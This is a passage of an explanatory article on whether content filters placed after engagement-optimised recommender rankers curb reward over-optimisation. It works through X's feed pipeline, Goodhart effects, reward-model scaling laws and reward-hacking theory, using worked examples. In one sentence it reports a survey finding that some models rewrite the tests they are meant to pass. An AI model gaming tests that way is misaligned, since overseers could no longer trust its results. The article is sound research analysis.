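# Do fixed content filters placed after a learned recommender limit reward over-optimisation?

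## How a recommender cascade works and what over-optimisation means

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user of a platform from a very large stock of posts, videos, songs or goods for sale. Most recommenders work by prediction. As De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a user is to click on, like, buy or watch each item, and the platform shows the items with the highest estimates. The learned policy is the trained part of the system, which turns a user's history and situation into scores or probabilities over items.

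After the policy ranks items on a large platform, fixed content rules remove some of the chosen items, push others down or change their order. Engagement (clicks, likes, watch time) is a rough stand-in for what users or designers care about, and a policy optimised strongly enough for it can start to make the feed worse. Whether the rules limit that damage depends partly on where they sit in the system and partly on what "limit" means.

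Engineers call the staged arrangement a cascade. Robin Burke introduced the term to recommender research in 2002 with his "cascade hybrid", in which one technique produces a coarse ranking and another refines it. His example was a restaurant recommender that ranked places by hand-built knowledge of cuisines, then used other diners' ratings only to break ties. Current feeds reverse this order. The learned policy ranks items first, and a fixed rule can then delete its top-ranked item. Some newer recommenders combine the stages into one generative model, but the cascade remains common.

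### One request through X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code, and its May 2026 release documents each stage of the "For You" feed (X, 2026). When a user opens the app, the system loads their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then generates candidates from two sources. The first supplies recent posts from followed accounts. The second searches posts from all other accounts with a two-tower model. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This matching takes little compute, which is why De Pasquale and colleagues call the two-tower model the standard design for searching a huge stock of items, with more expressive models ranking the results.

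X gave no item counts in May 2026, but two papers give figures for earlier versions of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the candidate set at about 1,700 posts per request in the 2025 version. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives roughly 1,500 for the 2023 version, about half of them from accounts the user follows.

The system then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted keywords. These filters mostly carry out the user's own choices, and none of them depends on the platform judging a post to be harmful.

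The surviving posts go to the learned policy, which at X is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. For each post it outputs 15 probabilities: that the user will like it, reply, repost, share, linger on it, follow the author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. (The 2023 system did this in two passes, with a simple statistical model thinning the pool before a large network scored the rest.) A weighted sum then turns the probabilities into one number:

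score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

The weights people assign to predicted actions strongly affect how posts rank. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, a user has a 2% chance of replying to one post, a 5% chance of reposting it and a 30% chance of liking it, for a score of 0.47. A second post with chances of 4%, 1% and 5% scores 0.575 and ranks higher. Li and Gao report that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.30 and 0.235, so the order flips although no prediction has changed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported from the same release that copying a post's link counts forty times as much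 as a like. Platforms revise such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, so any list of them dates quickly.

After summing, the system lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears among the candidates, and changes the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts by the adjusted score and keeps the top K posts; X did not state K in the May documentation. After this selection, the content filter removes posts that are deleted, spam, violent or gory, and a companion step thins out multiple branches of the same conversation. The user's feed consists of the remaining posts.

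The order of the stages is well documented, but little is public about how this content filter decides or how accurate it is. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one but still left out the systems that use X's language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said that publishing them would help bad actors get round them. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. They placed the components that decide what to filter and how to rank in their two least inspectable classes.

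### Three kinds of fixed filter

A fixed filter is a later stage that checks items' content and is not trained on the recommender's reward. It can still be a trained model. X's 2026 code, for example, includes trained classifiers for spam and violations of platform policy. Such a classifier counts as fixed as long as it is trained to predict whether a post breaks a rule, because the post's popularity then doesn't affect the result. People can also revise the rules as often as they like. But if they move a threshold to win back lost engagement, the filter is no longer fixed, because the reward then shapes it through their decisions.

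A hard filter excludes items outright. X's post-selection filter is a hard filter, so a post it catches cannot appear, however high its score.

Demotion lowers an item's score but leaves it eligible. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, unless the production settings override that default. Such a post needs a raw score one third higher than that of a post from a followed account to rank equally with it. This factor depends on who follows whom rather than on content, but a demotion for content can work the same way. High enough predicted engagement can offset a demotion, whereas a hard filter removes the item whatever its score.

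A re-ranker reorders a set of candidates based on which other candidates are in the set. X's rule on repeated authors is an example. The tenth post by one author may be as good as the first, but the system lowers its score only because the set contains the other nine. X needs a separate step for this because its transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates.

Li and Gao propose a gate that scales down a post's score when the predicted replies and quotations fall below a threshold. The gate demotes posts as a fixed filter might, but it is a change to the reward because it tests predicted behaviour instead of content. Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter already in place, and these approaches may produce different policies.

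### Proxy reward, true value and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that engineers train or select the policy to increase. At X, it is the weighted sum of actions. True value is what the designers or users want, such as being informed or not regretting the hour spent, and the proxy only approximates it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies incorrect ranking as the basic fault, and calls a proxy misspecified when it does not rank outcomes as the true objective would.

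Li and Gao found that, among tweets on X with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility ones. When the ranking score is a weighted sum, likes and reposts can compensate for missing replies, so the low-credibility tweets gain more exposure than they would under a rule that required replies. In a simulation calibrated on tweets from the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. The result depends on a simulation and on the assumption that replying takes more thought than liking, which is doubtful for angry replies. Still, it shows how a proxy can fail because of its form, whatever weights the engineers choose.

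The general problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation is the narrower case in which further gains in proxy reward lower true value. If a policy's proxy reward doubles while true value rises by only a tenth, the result is disappointing, but the policy is not yet over-optimised because true value is still rising.

To place the turn, one needs a measure of optimisation strength, meaning how far the policy has moved towards high proxy reward. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy and its starting point. It expresses how differently two policies distribute their choices. For every possible choice, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

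KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · log( new(x) / old(x) )

If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Suppose a starting policy shows news and celebrity gossip equally often. Training that shifts the split to 10% news and 90% gossip gives a divergence of 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and showing only gossip gives 0.69. The divergence includes changes that don't affect the reward, so it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not how much harm the change has done.

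### The rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied models trained with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true value. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

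They optimised in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy step by step towards answers with high proxy scores. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and produces n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence of best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

Proxy scores kept rising under both methods. Gold scores rose, flattened and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score R followed

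best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that the formula still held. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score falls more slowly after the peak and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. A moderately over-optimised policy can therefore still be better than one with no optimisation at all.

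Why does the gold score fall, and not merely level off? Gao and colleagues turn to a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy is true value plus noise, and selecting for high proxy scores selects partly for luck. With normally distributed value and noise, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

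With equal variances, half the gain is real, so true value still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. A fall in true value needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal kind of over-optimisation, in which the policy moves into regions where the proxy had little training data and its link with true value weakens. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond it. The causal kind arises when a feature correlates with quality without producing it, so selecting for the feature doesn't improve quality. In the adversarial kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues' survey now includes models that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

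Larger proxies lowered b, so the gold score fell later and more gently. More comparisons also helped, once there were over about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

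Later work has confirmed the shape and begun to explain it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true value, they found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. When they corrected the training objective for answer length, a well-known symptom of over-optimisation, the problem persisted and may have got worse. They made this correction during training, whereas a filter is applied afterwards, but the result is a reason not to assume that removing one known symptom removes the problem.

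In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a proxy reward can safely be optimised given the amount of data it was trained on. They proved that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Beyond K ≈ log M, more divergence cannot increase this gain and may reduce the true reward. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with noiseless labels and about 95% with noisy ones, although a plain log M curve fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. Under this scaling, more data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

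It is unclear how much of this carries over to a feed. X's policy predicts behaviour and does not learn by trial and error, and De Pasquale and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as still largely experimental in production recommenders. But taking the top scores out of 1,700 candidates closely resembles best-of-n sampling. If the candidates were random draws from a starting policy and the feed had a single slot, picking the top-scoring candidate would produce a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats from that policy, well inside the range that Gao and colleagues explored. This comparison is a loose inference, because candidate generation is already selective and a feed shows many posts.

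A more serious difference is what the proxy stands for. A recommender has two gaps, one between predicted and actual engagement and another between actual engagement and true value. The experiments measured something like the first gap, the error of a model trained on correct labels. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. In a recommender, that mismatch is the main worry, and fresh behavioural data does not fix it because the new data still records engagement, not true value. For feeds, the rise and fall is a well-supported hypothesis, but the position of the peak is unknown.

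### Three meanings of "limit"

A fixed filter could limit over-optimisation by capping how harmful any single post shown to users can be, whatever scores the policy gives. The average post shown can still get steadily worse.

A filter could also cap the proxy reward gained. If the rules exclude the posts with the highest predicted engagement, the policy has less to gain from further optimisation. The platform can easily check for such a cap because it already measures engagement. However, the cap protects true value only indirectly, since losing clicks helps only if those clicks were the damaging ones.

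In the most demanding sense of "limit", the filter must stop true value from ever falling, so that more optimisation never leaves users worse off. A filter that doesn't achieve this may still raise the whole curve or move its peak further out, and both are worth having. But a platform that keeps optimising will pass the later peak too.

A video service's filter might catch every clip of real violence and so limit how bad the worst recommended video can be. The recommender may still fill a viewer's evening with videos whose titles promise more than they deliver. Watch time would then rise, and viewers would regret more of what they watched, even though no video broke a content rule.

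## What a filter changes when the policy is already trained

If engineers add a hard filter to a recommender after training its policy, and don't train it further, the policy gives every item the same score as before. The filter only shrinks the set of items that can reach a user.

### The same optimisation over fewer items

Suppose a policy ranks items by score for a feed with ten slots. If the filter blocks three of the top ten, the system removes them and moves up the next three allowed items. The feed then holds the ten highest-scoring allowed items. Removing every forbidden item before ranking would produce the same ten in the same order.

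The same holds for a policy that chooses at random. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy picks item x, and let P be the probability that a pick passes the filter. After a rejection the system draws again. Item x can come up on the first draw, or on the second after one rejection, and so on, so its final probability is

p(x) + (1 − P)·p(x) + (1 − P)²·p(x) + … = p(x) / P

The filter sets the probability of each blocked item to zero and divides the probability of each allowed item by P, the total probability the policy gave to allowed items. This doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed items.

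Now let optimisation strength, written β, set how steeply the policy favours high scores, with each item's probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). (With a uniform starting policy, this is the exact solution when engineers maximise proxy reward minus a KL divergence penalty, and β is one over the weight of the penalty.) For two allowed items x and y, the odds are

p(x) / p(y) = exp( β × (proxy of x − proxy of y) )

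with the filter or without it. If a misleading title adds one point to an item's proxy reward, it multiplies the item's odds by e^β in both systems. A filter that doesn't check titles therefore leaves the pressure towards misleading titles exactly where it was.

The equality holds only if the list is deep enough to refill from and the scores don't depend on the other candidates. X's feed meets these conditions only roughly. Its content filter runs after the cut to the top K posts, so a blocked post can leave a batch short. The penalty for repeated authors comes before the cut, so a post that the filter later deletes may already have pushed down other posts by the same author.

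### A worked example

An invented stock of 24 items shows the effect in numbers. Each item has a usefulness u, a harmful feature b that the filter checks, such as graphic violence, and a harmful feature c that it doesn't check, such as a title that promises more than the video delivers. Both harmful features attract clicks:

proxy reward = u + b + c

true value = u − b − c

| Item | u | b | c | Proxy reward | True value |
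|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 | −5 |
| Twenty others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule forbids high values of b, so the filter blocks C. It lets D through because D has a low value of b. For now the filter makes no mistakes.

At β = 0.5, item A has a weight of e^2.5 = 12.18, D has e^3 = 20.09, B has e^3.5 = 33.12, and each of the twenty others has 1. The allowed weights add up to 85.4, and the average true value is

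(5 × 12.18 + 2 × 20.09 − 1 × 33.12) / 85.4 = 0.80

Without the filter, C adds a weight of 90.0 and the average drops to −2.18. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

| β | True value, no filter | True value, filter | Average c, no filter | Average c, filter | Rejection rate | −log₂ P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 22% | 0.36 |
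| 0.5 | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.79 | 51% | 1.04 |
| 1 | −4.10 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 2.87 | 83% | 2.55 |
| 2 | −4.91 | −0.55 | 0.07 | 3.58 | 98% | 5.59 |
| No upper limit | −5 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 100% | No upper limit |

Without the filter, optimisation does harm from the start. With the filter, true value triples before it peaks just below β = 0.5. It returns to near its starting level at β = 1, drops below zero at about β = 1.24, and then approaches −1, the true value of B. So the filter limits the harm of the worst item and caps proxy reward at 7 instead of 9, but it doesn't stop true value from falling.

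The filter also increases exposure to the feature that it doesn't check. At β = 1 the average c is 2.87 with the filter and 0.49 without it, because the largest share of C's probability moves to B when the filter removes C. Users are still far better off, since removing C helps them more than the extra exposure to B harms them. But a researcher who measured only misleading titles would conclude that the violence filter had made the feed worse.

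Extending the rule to B helps but does not solve the problem. True value then peaks at about 2.7 and declines to 2 as the policy settles on D. True value rises to 5 without falling only if the filter also blocks D, whose faults are mild, because proxy reward and true value agree on everything that is left.

These numbers show only that true value can fall even with a perfect filter. If the forbidden items in another stock were the only ones on which proxy reward and true value disagreed, the same filter would prevent the fall entirely.

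### What the rejection rate can reveal

A platform cannot observe true value directly, but it can count how often its filter blocks the policy's choices. The last column of the table gives this rate in bits as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a choice passes, so each extra bit halves that probability. This is also the KL divergence of the filtered policy from the unfiltered one, in bits, because the filter divides every allowed probability by the same P. In this sense it measures how much the filter intervenes. In the example, it rises from 0.06 bits with no optimisation to 2.55 bits at β = 1.

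The slope of the natural logarithm of P shows when to expect such growth:

d(ln P)/dβ = average proxy of allowed choices − average proxy of all choices

P falls whenever the blocked choices have a higher average proxy reward than the allowed ones. A rejection rate that rises with optimisation therefore shows that the proxy is moving the policy towards content the platform has already decided it doesn't want. This is evidence of a fault in the proxy, and it takes almost no effort to collect.

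The rejection rate rises from 4% at β = 0 to 51% at β = 0.5 as the filtered feed improves, then to 83% at β = 1 as the feed gets worse. The rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show where the feed's quality peaks.

The rejection rate can also fail to reveal over-optimisation. If the stock had never contained C, the filter would reject nothing at any β, and the filtered column of the table would be unchanged, including its fall. If the filter blocked one of the twenty dull items instead of C, the rejection rate would start at 4% and shrink towards zero as the policy shifted from dull items to C. The rejection rate for spam that few people click on would follow this pattern. A stricter rule or a wave of forbidden uploads can raise the rate even if the policy hasn't changed, so a fair comparison requires running the old and new policies on the same requests, stock and rules. Training the policy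 with the filter in place can also lower the rate, which would make it a weaker signal of over-optimisation.

High rejection rates can also exhaust the list of candidates. To fill 50 slots when the filter blocks 83% of choices, a system needs about 290 ranked posts. At 98% it needs about 2,400, more than the roughly 1,700 candidates per request in X's 2025 code.

### The case for a filter

Unlike changes to the reward, a hard filter blocks every forbidden video it recognises, however strongly the policy was optimised. It helps most when the policy is most dangerous. In the example, the filter raises true value by 0.22 points when the policy is not optimised at all and by more than 4 points at β = 1.

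There is also an argument from economics for keeping rules out of the training objective. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways to build a predictor. Engineers can weight the training loss by the costs of different errors, or they can train the predictor to give accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a post is violent. Wrongly removing a harmless post costs the platform cFP, and missing a violent one costs cFN. The best rule is to remove the post when the probability reaches

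cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 10%. If the platform later decides a miss is only four times as bad, it raises the threshold to 20% without retraining anything.

In the simplest setting, weighted training leads to the same decisions as unweighted training followed by a decision rule. Gans argues that the decisions differ in practice because engineers also penalise complexity during training, which draws predictions towards the middle. Weighted training can then give two kinds of post nearly the same score even when a later decision depends on the difference between them, and no threshold can recover that difference. He proves that unweighted training followed by the best decision rule does at least as well for any decision problem, provided that weighting makes extra information less valuable to the learner. This condition can fail, for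 example when one of the weights in a common loss function exceeds 1. Weighted training can also do better when people find it hard to use probabilities well.

Gans doesn't discuss feeds in this argument, but applied to them, the result favours a separate layer of rules that staff can revise quickly. It gives less support to the rest of the usual arrangement, in which a content filter applies a few prohibitions to a ranking by engagement. In Gans's model, the later step starts from an accurate forecast of the outcome and applies everything the decision-maker cares about. In a feed, no step after the filter accounts for the concerns that the ranking and the prohibitions leave out.

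### Extreme errors and catastrophic Goodhart

A filter could do more than remove individual bad items if the items it blocks are also the ones on which the proxy is most wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat proxy reward as true value plus an error and show that the result of optimising the proxy depends heavily on how often the error is extreme.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something huge, usually one is huge and the other is ordinary. So if the error has a heavy tail and true value does not, an item with an enormous proxy reward probably has an enormous error and ordinary true value.

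A KL divergence penalty, the usual way to limit optimisation, also fails when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x². A policy that shows items with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to average proxy reward and moves only about 0.08 nats from its starting point. With errors above a million, the policy can gain at least the same 10 points by showing such items 0.001% of the time, and it moves about 0.00015 nats. If the chance shrinks exponentially instead, as e^(−x), the 1% policy has to move about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, for any proxy reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. If true value has a light tail, the true value of these policies stays close to that of the starting policy. This outcome is called catastrophic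 Goodhart, although it is milder than the losses in the worked example, because optimisation only fails to improve true value.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar result for a selector that accepts only items whose proxy reward passes a threshold. If error and true value are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of accepted items returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. Selecting by threshold looks more like picking the top of a ranked list than applying a KL penalty does.

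A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe, and here a content filter may help. Suppose that a few shocking clips account for the most extreme errors in predicted watch time. Blocking shocking clips would cut off the tail. In the worked example, the largest gap between proxy reward and true value falls from 14 to 8 when the filter removes C. But this is an inference from the theorem, which says nothing about content rules, and a content rule sets no ceiling on the proxy reward of what it allows. If harmless-looking quizzes have equally extreme errors, the tail survives. (Every real stock is finite, so its rewards are bounded in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well.)

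Even a complete cut-off wouldn't guarantee that optimisation keeps raising true value, because their result requires errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed. Independence is hard to relax. They describe a case in which only items of middling value have any error. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value, yet selecting for ever higher proxy reward picks middling items with large positive errors.

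The available measurements are consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in the most realistic test, but one test on random text was inconclusive. They then searched for sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have diverged by more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. These tails look light, although the search couldn't cover every sequence. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true scores fall in the same kind of system, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value depend on each other.

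Feeds are likely to have this problem badly, because features that inflate engagement, such as outrage or a misleading title, often lower true value. The worked example includes this dependence, since b and c raise proxy reward and lower true value by the same amount. True value falls in the example even though the filtered rewards have almost no tail.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise without limit

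In the most demanding sense of "limit", more proxy reward must never mean less true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. The definition ignores how the optimiser searches, so an unhackable proxy is safe under any algorithm and any amount of optimisation.

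Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but a set of clean rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

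The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When policies can mix their choices in any proportion, the requirement for an unhackable proxy is much stricter. If a set of policies contains an open region, the proxy must rank all policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, except when a reward rates every policy the same. Containing an open region means roughly that some policy stays in the set after any small change to its probabilities. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't relax the requirement, because both sets still contain open regions.

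Proxy reward and true value can rank single items in the same order but rank policies differently. Suppose a blank post has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0, a repair guide has 1 and 3, and a film has 3 and 4. Both measures rank the film first and the blank post last. A policy that always shows the guide gets 1 in proxy reward and 3 in true value. A policy that shows the blank post half the time and the film half the time gets 1.5 and 2, so moving from the guide to the mixture raises proxy reward and lowers true value. The mixture doesn't need randomness, since a platform with two users can show the film to one and the blank post to the other.

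Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling optimisation. A filter does limit the set, but the policy can still divide its probability among the allowed items in any proportion. The smaller set has fewer dimensions and still contains an open region within them, so the theorem applies again with the allowed items as the only possible actions. This step is an inference, because the paper doesn't consider filters. If it is right, a filter makes an engagement score unhackable only when engagement and true value rank every mixture of the allowed items identically, or in the trivial case where one of them rates all allowed items the same.

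A different theorem applies when the platform can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But nothing suggests that predicted clicks would be such a proxy.

The definition is very strict, as its authors acknowledge. In the film and guide example, the proxy is hackable even though a platform that optimised it fully would show everyone the film, which has the highest true value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some starting policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy, a condition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate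 Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally.

Under this definition, the worked example is somewhat more favourable to the filter. When a policy chooses uniformly among all 24 items, proxy reward and true value have a correlation of −0.17, so engagement doesn't even qualify as a proxy. Removing C raises the correlation to +0.48, which makes engagement a reasonable target. It is still hackable, because full optimisation leads to B, which has a true value of −1, while the uniform policy averages 0.26. A platform that checked engagement against user surveys before optimising hard would find a healthy correlation and could wrongly conclude that engagement was safe to optimise.

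### Attributes missing from both the reward and the rules

Skalse and colleagues show that true value can fall. Under further assumptions, it must fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, there is a limit on how much of them can exist together, and a proxy includes only some of them.

One of their examples is a feed in which ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being matter equally, so true value is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention is modelled as a cap of 100 on the sum of the attributes' squares. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality, and put only those two in the proxy. The best possible feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Fully optimising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to 7.07 each and reduces diversity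 and well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1. A feed that starts out rich in diversity and well-being can therefore improve before it gets worse.

As long as an attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum, the system can take a little from it and use the freed attention to raise revenue. So if optimisation settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. A second theorem shows that every proxy that leaves something out eventually does harm, whatever algorithm optimises it. The theorem assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

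A content filter fits naturally into Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a floor under an omitted attribute, though they don't model one themselves. Suppose the content rules stop community well-being from dropping below 4. Full optimisation then gives 6.48 each to revenue and quality, 4 to well-being and nothing to diversity. The total is 17.0, about halfway from 14.1 back to 20. With a floor of 4 under diversity as well, the total is 19.7. Both theorems allow any set of minimum values, so they still apply with the floors in place. Well-being ends up exactly at its floor, and any omitted attribute without a good floor drops as far as it can, so even one such attribute is enough for the harm to return.

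The inference has two weaknesses. A content rule judges posts one at a time, and a community can get worse even if every post passes, so a real filter probably enforces a floor less reliably than the model assumes. The model also assumes that attention can always move smoothly from one attribute to another. A finite stock of posts allows only a limited number of these trades, which bounds the loss, as in the worked example, which stops at −1.

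In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, over-optimisation would disappear if the system held every omitted attribute constant while raising the ones in the proxy, and if the proxy weighed those as people do. A filter would therefore have to do much more than ban bad posts. It would need to cover every attribute the reward leaves out, and they point out that this set is presumably large and unknown to designers.

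### Items the policy never nominated

So far the filter has always had something to refill the feed with. A re-ranker, or any filter late in a cascade, works on a finite candidate set, and the policy has already decided what goes into it. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, separate the two sources of loss. Regret is the difference between the best available item and the one the user gets. In a system where one stage nominates candidates and another chooses among them,

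regret = (best item overall − best nominated item) + (best nominated item − item shown)

The first bracket is the nominators' regret and the second is the ranker's. Hron and colleagues measure regret in user feedback, such as ratings or watch time, but the middle terms cancel whatever the unit, so the identity also holds for true value. A re-ranker can reduce the second bracket to zero but can't change the first.

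In the worked example, suppose a strongly optimised policy nominates its top two items, C and B, and the filter removes C. Even a re-ranker that knows every item's true value can then only show B, which is worth −1, while A is worth 5. The regret of 6 comes entirely from nomination. With three nominations, the re-ranker can choose D, and the regret falls to 3. With four, it can choose A. Lengthening the candidate list therefore helps more than improving the re-ranking rule, at least until the list includes the good items.

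Hron and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated recommendation on Amazon product data, where correctly guessing a product's category stood in for a click. The nominators caused most of the regret when few of them supplied candidates, but the ranker became the main source as their number grew. About 10% of the items gave the best possible reward, so ten nominators guessing at random from separate pools would include at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Good items may be much rarer for a given user on a real platform, and Hron and colleagues had no production system to test. They also proved that two common ways of training nominators separately from the rest of the recommender can each leave it with regret that keeps growing in proportion to its use, however much data it collects.

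Recent offline tests show how tight the restriction can be. On a dataset of Amazon films, the 100 candidates from the first stage contained on average only 2.95% of the items relevant to a user. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves that no re-ranker of those candidates, even one given the right answers, can average more than 0.0295 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender's 30 best candidates included the item that the user took next for only 11.9 to 23.4% of validation users. These figures are based on what people went on to choose, which is only a proxy for what was good for them. The same arithmetic applies to true value, but neither study measured how many of the missing items would have left users better off.

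The loss is also easy to overlook, because tests of a late stage usually compare it with other ways of ordering the same candidates. A diversity re-ranker could rank best of five on such a test even though all five were given only thirty variations on B. *CASP* (2026), a method for choosing two-stage recommenders from logged data, is based on the observation that the first stage changes which items the ranker can choose from, so judging the stages separately can favour the wrong candidate generator.

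## What the policy learns when it is trained with the filter in place

Deployed recommenders keep training on logs of what they showed and how users responded, so a filter that changes what users see also changes the next policy's training data.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe this loop at YouTube, where their policy picks candidates from a stock of millions of videos. New data arrive every several hours, and the policy goes through many updates before the next version goes live. The data therefore come from older versions, and also from other recommenders on the site that choose quite differently. To correct for this, the training algorithm multiplies the effect of each logged choice by

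(probability under the new policy) / (probability under the logging policy)

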